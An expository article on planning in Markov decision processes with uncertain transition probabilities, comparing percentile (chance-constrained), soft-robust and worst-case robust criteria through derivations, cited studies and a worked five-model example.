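# Percentile, chance-constrained and soft-robust criteria as alternatives to worst-case robust Markov decision processes

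## Planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices, each of which brings an immediate reward and affects the situation in which the next choice is made. Operations researchers took up such models in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to manage inventories. MDPs are now also the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. Planning with an MDP requires the probabilities of moving from each situation to the next. In practice, these are estimated from limited observations and contain some error, so a plan that looks excellent under the estimates can do badly under the true probabilities.

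The best-known approach, the robust MDP, considers all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. That worst case may be barely credible, so other approaches account for how credible each possibility is. A percentile criterion, also called a chance-constrained criterion, maximises the return that the plan will reach with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A soft-robust criterion balances the average return against the average return in the bad cases. A planner can also optimise for the worst case among only the most probable possibilities.

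### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the decision-maker takes action a in state s, the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the decision-maker receives a reward r(s, a, s′). Together, these probabilities form the transition model. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give the example of an online shop in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the customer's basket and willingness to continue shopping, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit, received at checkout.

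A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, may use every state and action so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these may be deterministic, with one action in each situation, or randomised, with a probability for each action. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that history-dependent policies may be hard to store and deploy, and that a doctor would struggle to explain a treatment picked by a random number generator.

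The return of a policy π under a transition model P is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

R(π, P) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … )

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. The expectation averages over the random outcomes of the model P.

When the planner knows P, finding the best policy is easy. Write v(s) for the highest return obtainable from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

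v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ),

which equates the value of a state with the best available combination of the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the system lands. Value iteration solves it by repetition. The planner starts from any guess for v, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and continues. Each sweep shrinks the largest error across the states by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the true values.

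One of Grand-Clément's examples, with a start state, a good state and a bad state, illustrates value iteration. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p, while action 2 reverses these probabilities. Both states lead straight back to the start. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0. Suppose p = 1 and γ = 0.9. If all values are initially zero, value iteration estimates the start state's value as 0.90 after two iterations, 1.63 after four and 2.22 after six, converging to the exact value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74. The optimal policy takes an action in each state that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, which at the start is action 1.

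The best policy in this example is stationary and deterministic. More generally, every MDP with a known transition model has a stationary deterministic policy that does at least as well as every history-dependent one from every starting state. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the planner has nothing to learn from it. Much of the difficulty in planning with uncertain transition probabilities comes from losing this property.

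Value iteration also needs little computation, since one sweep takes a number of arithmetic operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. By contrast, several of the problems that arise when the model is uncertain are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, so small or specially structured instances may still be manageable.

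### From data to a distribution over models

The obvious way to plan from data is to count how often each transition occurred, treat the frequencies as the true probabilities, and run value iteration. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, observed that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, and that this is unsurprising when the parameters are estimates. The planner's estimate also tends to be too high, because the action with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value the data exaggerate. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, measured it on an MDP with five states and three actions, using 100 observations from a random policy. On average,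 the policy they computed from raw frequencies earned significantly less than they had estimated from those frequencies.

A Bayesian planner keeps track of epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about which transition model is the true one. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition models that expresses beliefs before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each model by the probability of the observed data under that model, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

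For a single state and action, updating the prior only requires adding counts. For example, running a machine in good order may leave it in good order, worn or broken. The unknowns are three probabilities that sum to one, and the standard prior for them is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter φᵢ for each next state i, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(φᵢ − 1), where pᵢ is the probability of moving to state i. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every combination of the three probabilities is equally likely. If ten runs then leave the machine in good order seven times, worn twice and broken once, the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters (1 + 7, 1 + 2, 1 + 1) = (8, 3, 2). Its mean is each parameter divided by their total of 13, which gives 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. These values are a little closer to even than the raw frequencies of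 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The posterior also shows how uncertain that mean is. After ten runs, the probability of staying in good order has a standard deviation of 0.13. After a hundred runs with outcomes in the same proportions, the parameters are (71, 21, 11) and the standard deviation falls to about 0.045. Doing the same for every state and action, and treating the resulting posteriors as independent, gives a posterior over complete transition models.

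That posterior covers infinitely many models, and few calculations can handle it directly, so Lobo and colleagues replace it with a finite sample of weighted models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report an objection by Bertuccelli and co-workers that a sample must be very large to represent the posterior adequately. When there are few data, a statement such as "this return holds with probability 90 per cent" depends heavily on the planner's prior.

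### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

Even a planner who knew the true model could not predict the rewards of a particular run, because the transitions are random. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty with two thought experiments. The first is to run the same policy many times in a single MDP, where the total rewards differ only by chance. The second is to draw several MDPs from the posterior, run the policy many times in each, and record only the average total for each MDP. The remaining differences between these averages reflect uncertainty about the model.

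*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi service. At the start of each day, the navigation system does not know which roads are busy, and it finds out as the taxis drive on them. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings cause random delays however much it learns. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make the trip extremely long.

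Percentile, soft-robust and worst-case criteria for uncertain MDPs usually address only epistemic uncertainty. The return R(π, P) is already averaged over chance within each model, so the only remaining uncertainty is about P. A policy with an expected return of 8 under the true model may still earn far less on an unlucky run, and none of these criteria guards against that. Rigter and colleagues instead apply their risk measure to the total reward of a single run, which covers both uncertainty about P and chance within each model.

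Uncertainty about the transition model can also be static, where one draw from the posterior fixes the model for every step, or resampled, where each step uses an independent draw from the same distribution. A machine with an unknown defect is a static case, while day-to-day weather is closer to the resampled one. A planner who has estimated one real system from data will usually have the static case in mind.

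The two assumptions differ in what the planner can learn. In the example with the good and bad states, let p be either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the uncertainty is static, every stationary policy has an average return of 2.37, half the maximum of 4.74, because its gain under one model equals its loss under the other. A history-dependent policy can do much better. Grand-Clément's version picks a random action in the first round and observes the next state. From then on, it repeats that action if the state was good and switches if it was bad, which gives a return of 4.29 under either model. If p is instead redrawn at every step, the result of the first round does not help predict the second, and all policies average 2.37. Lobo and colleagues make the same point with chemotherapy. A patient's condition partly reveals how the patient responds to treatment, but a doctor can use this information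 only by assuming that the response does not change at random between visits.

The two assumptions give different average returns even when there is nothing to decide. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a process with a single action that pays 1 at each step until it ends. At each step it continues with probability X, where X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is ½. If X is drawn once and stays fixed, the return is 1 / (1 − X/2), and its average over X is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. If X is redrawn at every step, the average is 4/3, about 1.333, which is also the return of the "average model" with X = ½. The first average is higher because 1 / (1 − X/2) is convex in X, so values of X above ½ raise the average more than values below ½ lower it. "Posterior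 mean return" always refers to the average of the models' returns, which can differ from the return of the average model.

The choice between static and resampled uncertainty also affects computation. Benyamine and colleagues note that finding the policy with the best average return over several models is NP-hard when the uncertainty is static, but that methods like value iteration solve the resampled version efficiently.

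### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Fix a policy, and let Z be its return when the model is a draw from the posterior. The planner chooses in advance a failure probability δ, the probability with which the return may fall below the promised level. The value at risk (VaR) is the highest level that the planner can promise on those terms:

VaR(Z) = max { y : Pr(Z ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ }

With δ = 0.10, it is the largest return that the policy reaches with posterior probability at least 90 per cent. VaR does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, since it is the average return over the worst fraction δ of the posterior. Where Z has a continuous distribution, that is simply the expected return given that Z is no higher than its VaR. A posterior made up of separate weighted models needs more care, because the boundary of the worst fraction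 may fall in the middle of one model's weight. A formula that Lobo and colleagues use handles both cases:

CVaR(Z) = max over b of ( b − E( max(b − Z, 0) ) / δ )

For each threshold b, the formula subtracts from b the expected shortfall below b, multiplied by 1/δ. The best threshold is the VaR, where the formula gives the tail average. Rigter and colleagues equivalently describe CVaR as the lowest expected return an adversary can cause if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/δ and the probabilities must still sum to one. CVaR is never higher than VaR at the same δ.

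Papers on these criteria use α in two different ways. Rigter and colleagues use it for the size of the bad tail, so a small α is very cautious. Lobo and colleagues and Benyamine and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so an α close to 1 is cautious, and α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5 per cent. From here on, δ is the size of the tail, and a smaller δ is more cautious. It equals α in the notation of Rigter and colleagues and 1 − α in that of the other two papers.

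### An example with five models

A small invented example compares the criteria on the same numbers. The posterior consists of five transition models, and the planner must choose one of four policies. Each entry in the table is the return of a policy under one model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
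| Policy A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −20 |
| Policy C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Policy A performs very well under the two most probable models and poorly under the rest. Policy B performs steadily under every model except the least probable, where it does disastrously. Policy C performs modestly under every model, and policy D's performance declines gradually as the models become less probable.

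D has a posterior mean return of 0.40 × 8 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 6.75 and a minimum return of 2. With δ = 0.10, its VaR is the highest return it reaches with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.90. D returns at least 2 with certainty, at least 3 with probability 0.95, and at least 5 with probability 0.85, so its VaR is 3.

The worst tenth of the posterior consists of all of model 5's weight, 0.05, and half of model 4's, also 0.05. The CVaR is therefore the average of their returns, 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The formula gives the same value, since at b = 3 the expected shortfall is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and 3 − 0.05 / 0.10 = 2.5. Averaging over every model in which D returns 3 or less would give 2.67, which is too high because it counts all of model 4's weight.

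Weighted models can also produce ties, where δ equals a cumulative weight. At δ = 0.05, D returns at least 3 with probability exactly 0.95, so its VaR is still 3 under the definition above. The VaR formula in Lobo and colleagues gives 2, because it takes the lower end of the range when there is a tie. At δ = 0.10 there is no tie for D, and both definitions give 3.

A planner who considered only the posterior mean return would choose A, whose mean of 7.00 is 0.25 higher than D's. However, A returns 1 under three models with a combined posterior probability of 30 per cent.

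## Maximising a return that is reached with a chosen probability

A planner who must promise someone a result may not accept the risk that comes with policy A. Under the percentile criterion, the planner decides at the outset how large a chance of falling short is acceptable. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, put the criterion forward for MDPs with uncertain parameters, and their 2010 paper examined which versions of it a computer can solve. The planner fixes the failure probability δ and then solves

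maximise y over policies π and levels y, subject to Pr( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is the posterior probability. For any one policy, the largest y that satisfies the constraint is its VaR, so the criterion selects the policy with the highest VaR. For the four policies in the example, the VaR at several values of δ is as follows.

| | δ = 0.04 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.20 | δ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
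| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy B | −20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

At δ = 0.10 the planner chooses B, which returns at least 6 under every model except model 5. That model has a weight of 0.05, which is within the allowed 0.10. A planner with δ below 0.05 would choose C, and one with δ = 0.30 would choose A.

### The case for a stated confidence

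Delage and Mannor defend percentile criteria as a natural way to balance optimistic and pessimistic views of the uncertainty. In the table, changing δ moves the planner from one view to the other. In the talk *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, Mannor (2007) contrasts the approach with ignoring the uncertainty and hoping for the best, and with expecting the worst. The aim of percentile criteria is a policy that performs well "most of the time".

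The talk also gives evidence that the uncertainty matters even with a lot of data. Mannor and co-workers modelled a clothing retailer's catalogue mailings as an MDP with 64 states and estimated it from each of 250 subsamples of the customer records, with 657,000 observations per subsample. The estimated values ranged from about $24 to $31, with a standard deviation of $2.

As δ approaches zero, the percentile criterion becomes the worst case over the whole posterior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this worst case useless for a Dirichlet posterior, because such a posterior rules out no transition probabilities. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single transition that leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The three probabilities have a Dirichlet posterior with parameters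 (10, 10, 1). If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the return is 0.25 − 1.25p, so the worst model has p = 1 and a return of −1.

The percentile calculation accounts for how improbable that model is. Under this posterior, the probability that p exceeds a level t is (1 − t)²⁰. With δ = 0.2, the planner solves (1 − t)²⁰ = 0.2, which gives t = 0.077 and a guaranteed return of 0.15. (Lobo, Zick and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 0.17.) Roughly ten times as much data would make all three parameters ten times as large and raise the guarantee to about 0.18. The worst case would remain −1 however much data were collected.

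A guarantee that changes with the data can also inform decisions other than the choice of policy. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) argues that high-confidence guarantees make a policy less likely to disappoint the people who rely on it. If the guaranteed return is too low, they can collect more data or switch to another strategy before deployment. Delage and Mannor's 2007 paper also proposes an exploration strategy for planners who can spend money, time or computation on actions that reduce the uncertainty.

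### Known transitions and Gaussian rewards

Delage and Mannor found that the problem can be solved exactly and quickly in one important case, where the planner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, and the posterior for the rewards is Gaussian. The failure probability then refers to uncertainty about the rewards.

The derivation describes a policy by how often it uses each action. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

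x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. If r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, the return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·x for short. The occupancies must balance. For every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s, a, s′) x(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations comes from a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). With known rewards, planning therefore means maximising the linear function r·x under linear constraints, which is a linear program.

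Now let r be Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the return r·x has mean μ·x and standard deviation σ(x) = √(xᵀΣx). Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

Pr( r·x ≥ y ) = Φ( (μ·x − y) / σ(x) ).

This is at least 1 − δ exactly when y ≤ μ·x − z σ(x), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the normal quantile. The planner therefore maximises

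μ·x − z σ(x)

subject to the balance equations. The multiplier z is 1.28 for δ = 0.10, 1.64 for δ = 0.05 and 2.33 for δ = 0.01. Apart from the subtracted term, this is the problem that a planner who ignored the uncertainty would solve.

The result is a second-order cone program when δ is below one half. Such a program has a linear objective, and besides linear constraints it allows constraints that keep the Euclidean length of one linear expression below the value of another. The standard deviation σ(x) is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2) x, so the chance constraint takes the required form:

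‖ z Σ^(1/2) x ‖ ≤ μ·x − y

When z is positive, the points that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, and every local optimum is global. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) point out in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that standard commercial solvers handle such problems efficiently. At δ = ½, z is zero and the problem is the ordinary linear program with mean rewards. When δ exceeds ½, z is negative, so the objective increases with the standard deviation and the problem is no longer convex.

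The optimal policy may need to randomise, which is unnecessary in an MDP with known parameters. Suppose an MDP has one state, γ = 0.9 and two actions whose unknown rewards are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. The total discounted occupancy is 1 / (1 − γ) = 10. A planner who always takes the same action has a mean return of 10 with standard deviation 3, and can promise a return of 10 − 1.28 × 3 = 6.2 at δ = 0.10. Choosing each action half the time keeps the mean at 10 but reduces the standard deviation to 2.1, so the planner can promise 7.3. This policy diversifies across the two uncertain rewards, as an investor does with a portfolio of shares.

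Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) observe in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* that history-dependent policies produce the same set of occupancy measures as stationary ones, so considering only stationary policies loses nothing here. But their histories include only states and actions, not rewards. A planner who observed rewards along the way might learn which action was better and improve on both figures above.

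Mannor's talk tests the method on a machine with 50 states of wear, which the owner can repair or keep running in each period. Running the machine costs almost nothing until the last state, where the cost averages 100 with a variance of 800. A repair costs 130 on average, with a variance of 20 in the last state and 1 elsewhere. In the last state, running the machine is cheaper on average, but its cost is much less certain. The owner can be 99 per cent confident that running it will cost less than 166, and equally confident that a repair will cost less than 140.

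Mannor compared the chance-constrained policy with a nominal policy, which treats the mean costs as the true ones, and with a robust policy. The three policies schedule repairs differently. The talk shows their costs only as histograms with 99 per cent intervals, so it gives no figure for the chance-constrained policy's advantage. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Delage and Mannor found that robust policies are usually conservative.

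The same derivation works for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and some distributions with fatter tails, but with a different quantile in place of z. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the planner knows only the mean and covariance of the rewards and wants a promise that holds for every distribution with those values, the multiplier becomes √((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 0.10 this is 3, more than twice the Gaussian value, and the promise from the two-action example falls from 7.3 to 3.6. Ruan and colleagues instead guard against all distributions within a set distance of an elliptical one, which is equivalent to using the elliptical distribution itself with an adjusted risk level. For arbitrary reward distributions, the problem is NP-hard.

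### Dirichlet transitions

Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to deal with because they enter the balance equations. The same policy visits states at different rates under different models, so no single x describes it. Its return under a transition model P is

R(π, P) = p₀ᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π,

where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, r_π is the vector of its rewards and I is the identity matrix. The matrix inverse makes the return a nonlinear function of the uncertain quantities, and maximising its quantile is NP-hard in general.

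For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor used an approximation that Mannor and co-workers had developed to measure the bias in estimated values. Write P_π = P̂ + D, where P̂ is the posterior mean and D is the unknown deviation from it, and let X̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹. Then

(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = X̂ + γ X̂DX̂ + γ² X̂DX̂DX̂ + …

Averaging over the posterior removes the term with a single D, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The next term depends only on the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities, which have simple formulas for a Dirichlet distribution. Dropping everything after it gives

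F(π) = p₀ᵀ V̂ + γ² p₀ᵀ X̂ Q̂ V̂,

where V̂ = X̂r_π contains the values under the average model and Q̂ is the posterior average of DX̂D.

We can check the approximation on the earlier example of a process that earns a reward of 1 per step until it ends. Its continuation probability was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which is a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (1, 1), and γ was ½. The average model gives 1.333, and the true posterior mean is 1.386. The correction term is ¼ × (4/3)² × (1/12) × (4/3) = 0.049, so F is 1.383. The correction closes over nine-tenths of the gap between the average model's value and the true mean, even though the posterior is as spread out as a flat prior.

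Delage and Mannor proved that the policy with the highest F comes close to the best possible percentile guarantee. For δ up to one half, it falls short by at most an amount of order

1 / √(δ N*),

where N* is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, and so does keeping it constant when δ falls from 0.10 to 0.025. One rarely tried action is enough to make N* small and weaken the guarantee for the whole problem.

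With enough data, maximising F nearly maximises the δ-quantile of the return, even though F approximates the posterior mean and does not contain δ. The posterior standard deviation of a policy's return shrinks in proportion to 1/√N*, and by Chebyshev's inequality the δ-quantile of any distribution lies at most about 1/√δ standard deviations below its mean. The quantile therefore gets closer to the mean as data accumulate.

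The method therefore gives the same policy to a planner who accepts a 40 per cent chance of failure as to one who accepts 1 per cent. This does little harm when data are plentiful, but caution matters most when data are scarce. In the five-model example, maximising the mean selects A, whose guaranteed return at δ = 0.10 is only 1, compared with 6 for B.

F is also not concave in the policy, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global optimisation methods still find useful solutions, and Mannor said in a talk that the practical limit is around 1,000 states. Checking a given policy is much easier than finding the best one. The planner can draw models from the posterior, compute the policy's return in each and read off the quantile. The draws should be fresh to avoid the optimizer's curse.

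### Chance constraints on costs

In many problems the planner has one quantity to optimise and others to keep within limits. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the example of a factory owner who wants to minimise a machine's working cost while keeping its opportunity cost below a ceiling. If the owner does not know the opportunity costs exactly, a chance constraint can require the policy to respect the ceiling with a stated probability:

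Pr( d·x ≤ ξ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is the uncertain vector of costs, x is the occupancy measure and ξ is the ceiling. If the costs are Gaussian, the earlier derivation turns the constraint into the condition that the mean of d·x plus z times the standard deviation of d·x is at most ξ. This is again a second-order cone constraint when δ is below one half.

When there are several ceilings, the probability can apply to each one separately or to all of them at once. A planner who wants a 90 per cent probability of meeting two ceilings at once can allow each a 5 per cent chance of failure, since the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum. This raises the multiplier from 1.28 to 1.64 and may be more cautious than necessary, particularly if the costs tend to rise together. Nguyen and colleagues describe work by Varagapriya and co-workers that models the dependence between the constraints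 explicitly. It yields two second-order cone programs, which bound the best achievable value from above and below.

The mean and covariance in these formulas are usually estimates too. *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025) addresses this for linear programs in general by allowing a different elliptical distribution for each uncertain parameter and estimating the parameters of those distributions from samples, which may differ in size. This suits uncertain costs, which are coefficients of the objective and the ceilings in the MDP's linear program. Uncertain transition probabilities instead enter the balance equations, which a fixed x cannot satisfy under a whole range of models.

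Varagapriya notes that there is little research on constrained MDPs with uncertain transitions, and handles the uncertainty with a worst case instead of a probability. The true transition probabilities equal the observed ones plus a deviation from a set that the planner specifies, and the policy must respect every ceiling for every deviation in the set. The resulting problem has second-order cone constraints and products of unknowns, so it is no longer convex. Varagapriya also considers only stationary policies, which loses some performance. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, instead use a risk measure to look for policies that limit the risk of high long-term losses from not knowing the true costs and transition probabilities.

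### Chance constraints on a single run

The term "chance-constrained MDP" also has another meaning, in which the probability refers to the total cost of one run. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require that

Pr( c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is now a fixed budget. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and δ is the share of runs that may go over budget.

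The two kinds of constraint can favour opposite policies. Suppose a failed run costs 100, a successful one costs nothing, the limit is 20 and δ is 0.05. One policy fails in a tenth of runs under every model. Its expected cost is therefore always 10, so it satisfies the constraint on expected cost with certainty, but it violates the single-run constraint under every model. Another policy fails in every run under one model, which has posterior weight 0.10, and never fails under the others. It has a 10 per cent chance of an expected cost of 100 and so violates the constraint on expected cost, but it satisfies the single-run constraint under models with a combined weight of 0.90. Over a thousand runs, the first policy would fail about a hundred times under any model, while the second would have a 10 per cent chance of failing every time and would otherwise never fail.

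A single-run constraint depends on the whole distribution of the total cost, so the ordinary Bellman equation cannot handle it. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state. If q(s, b, h) is the probability of eventually overspending from state s with budget b at step h, then

q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where a is the policy's action and b′ is what remains of the budget after paying for it. The method rounds the initial budget down and each cost up, so that rounding errors can only overstate the probability. When the planner must learn P from samples, each step of the calculation uses the worst transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. Lu and Yi thus treat epistemic uncertainty with a worst case and reserve δ for chance within the model.

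They proved that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

|S| |A| · ( 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ) ρ²) ),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do substantially better. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the tolerated loss of return and ρ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that the planner has a solver for the constrained problem. It therefore shows that little data is enough, without showing that the computation is quick.

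Single-run constraints can lead a policy to give up on some runs when failing has a low cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* with two actions. One costs nothing and always ends in an unsafe state, while the other costs 1 and ends safely half the time. If the planner requires only a 25 per cent chance of safety, the lowest-cost policy picks between the two at random with equal probability, so half of its runs have no chance of ending safely. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60 per cent, the standard method likewise produced a robot that sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of the safe runs alone, which reduced the average cost of a successful delivery run from 21.8 to 19.7.

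### The cases that a quantile ignores

Maximising a quantile of the return can have a similar effect. Results under the excluded models do not count, so a policy can gain by sacrificing performance under them. This is why B is chosen in the five-model example. If its return under model 5 were −2,000 instead of −20, its quantile at δ = 0.10 would still be 6 and it would still be chosen, although its posterior mean would fall from 4.7 to −94.3. The criterion also ignores good results above the quantile. B is chosen over D even though D has a mean of 6.75, about 2 more than B, and never returns less than 2.

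The promised return can also change abruptly. For B it is 6 at δ = 0.05 and −20 at any smaller δ, so a slight revision of the posterior weights could reverse the decision. Promised returns also cannot be added across separate problems. Suppose a firm uses B at three sites whose unknown models are independent and have the same posterior. At δ = 0.10 the promised return is 6 for each site, but the chance that all three avoid the bad model is only 0.95³ = 0.857. The firm can promise a total of only 6 + 6 − 20 = −8, rather than 18. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when they describe VaR as not "coherent". Coherence requires, among other things, that pooling never make the promised total lower than the sum of the separate promises.

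A planner who cares about model 5 can choose a δ below 0.05, and in the example would then choose C and guarantee a return of 3. This works when the posterior consists of a few models that the planner can inspect. But with a continuous posterior over thousands of transition probabilities, some models lie outside the guarantee at every positive δ, and the planner may not know how low the return is under those models.

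Ruan and colleagues defend the quantile criterion on the ground that a quantile (VaR) is easier to estimate than a tail average (CVaR). They simulated a choice between two actions with fat-tailed rewards, one better than the other by a fixed percentage of the risk measure being used. The decision-maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each action and chose the one with the higher estimated VaR or CVaR at the 10 per cent level. Choosing by VaR identified the better action more often, even though the absolute difference to detect was larger for CVaR, and the advantage of VaR grew as the tails became fatter.

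That argument is strongest when the planner has only a fixed set of samples. A planner with an explicit posterior can draw as many models as the computer allows, which reduces the sampling error in either measure. But more draws cannot correct a mistaken prior, and the data correct it least in the far tail. The size of the doubtful values there affects an average over the tail but not a quantile.

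How much the excluded cases matter also depends on what happens after a failure. If a machine's owner can notice poor results and return to the old maintenance schedule, the loss is limited, and the probability of having to switch back may be the most useful thing to know. If a failure could be ruinous, the most important fact about B is that its average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, its CVaR, is −7, which is left out when B is described only by a return of 6 with 90 per cent confidence.

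## Balancing average return against the bad cases

Lobo and colleagues combine the posterior mean return with the CVaR in a single objective. Their soft-robust criterion gives a policy π the score

(1 − λ) · E( R(π, P) ) + λ · CVaR( R(π, P) ),

where the expectation and the CVaR both refer to the posterior over transition models. The planner chooses the weight λ, between 0 and 1, and the tail size δ that defines the CVaR. At λ = 0 only the average counts, and at λ = 1 only the average of the bad cases. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the four policies in the five-model example score as follows.

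| | Posterior mean | CVaR | Soft-robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Policy B | 4.70 | −7.00 | −1.15 |
| Policy C | 4.65 | 3.50 | 4.075 |
| Policy D | 6.75 | 2.50 | 4.625 |

The planner chooses D. Its mean return is 0.25 lower than A's, but its return in the worst tenth of the posterior is 1.5 higher. B, which the percentile criterion selects at the same δ, ranks last.

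### Three complaints about the percentile criterion

Lobo and colleagues criticise the percentile criterion on three grounds. It ignores the mean, so it gives no reason to prefer the better of two policies that reach the same quantile, and the resulting plans can be needlessly pessimistic. It ignores outcomes below the quantile, which makes it too optimistic for heavy-tailed problems, such as some investment portfolios. It is also non-convex and therefore hard to optimise. The usual workaround is to plan for the worst case over a confidence region, but these regions are often very large and produce overly cautious policies.

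The soft-robust criterion addresses the first two complaints. If B returned −2,000 under model 5, as in the earlier variation, its soft-robust score would fall from −1.15 to about −546. CVaR, unlike VaR, is also coherent, so when a firm pools several problems, the CVaR of the total return is never lower than the sum of the separate CVaRs. For the firm that uses B at three independent sites, the separate CVaRs add up to −21, while the CVaR of the total is −9.9.

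The soft-robust criterion only partly resolves the third complaint. CVaR is a concave function of the returns, so maximising it is a convex problem whenever the returns are linear in the planner's decision, as they are when only the rewards are uncertain. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly obtains a convex program by replacing a chance constraint on a posterior with a CVaR constraint. But when the transition probabilities are uncertain, the return is not linear in the policy, and the soft-robust problem is NP-hard too.

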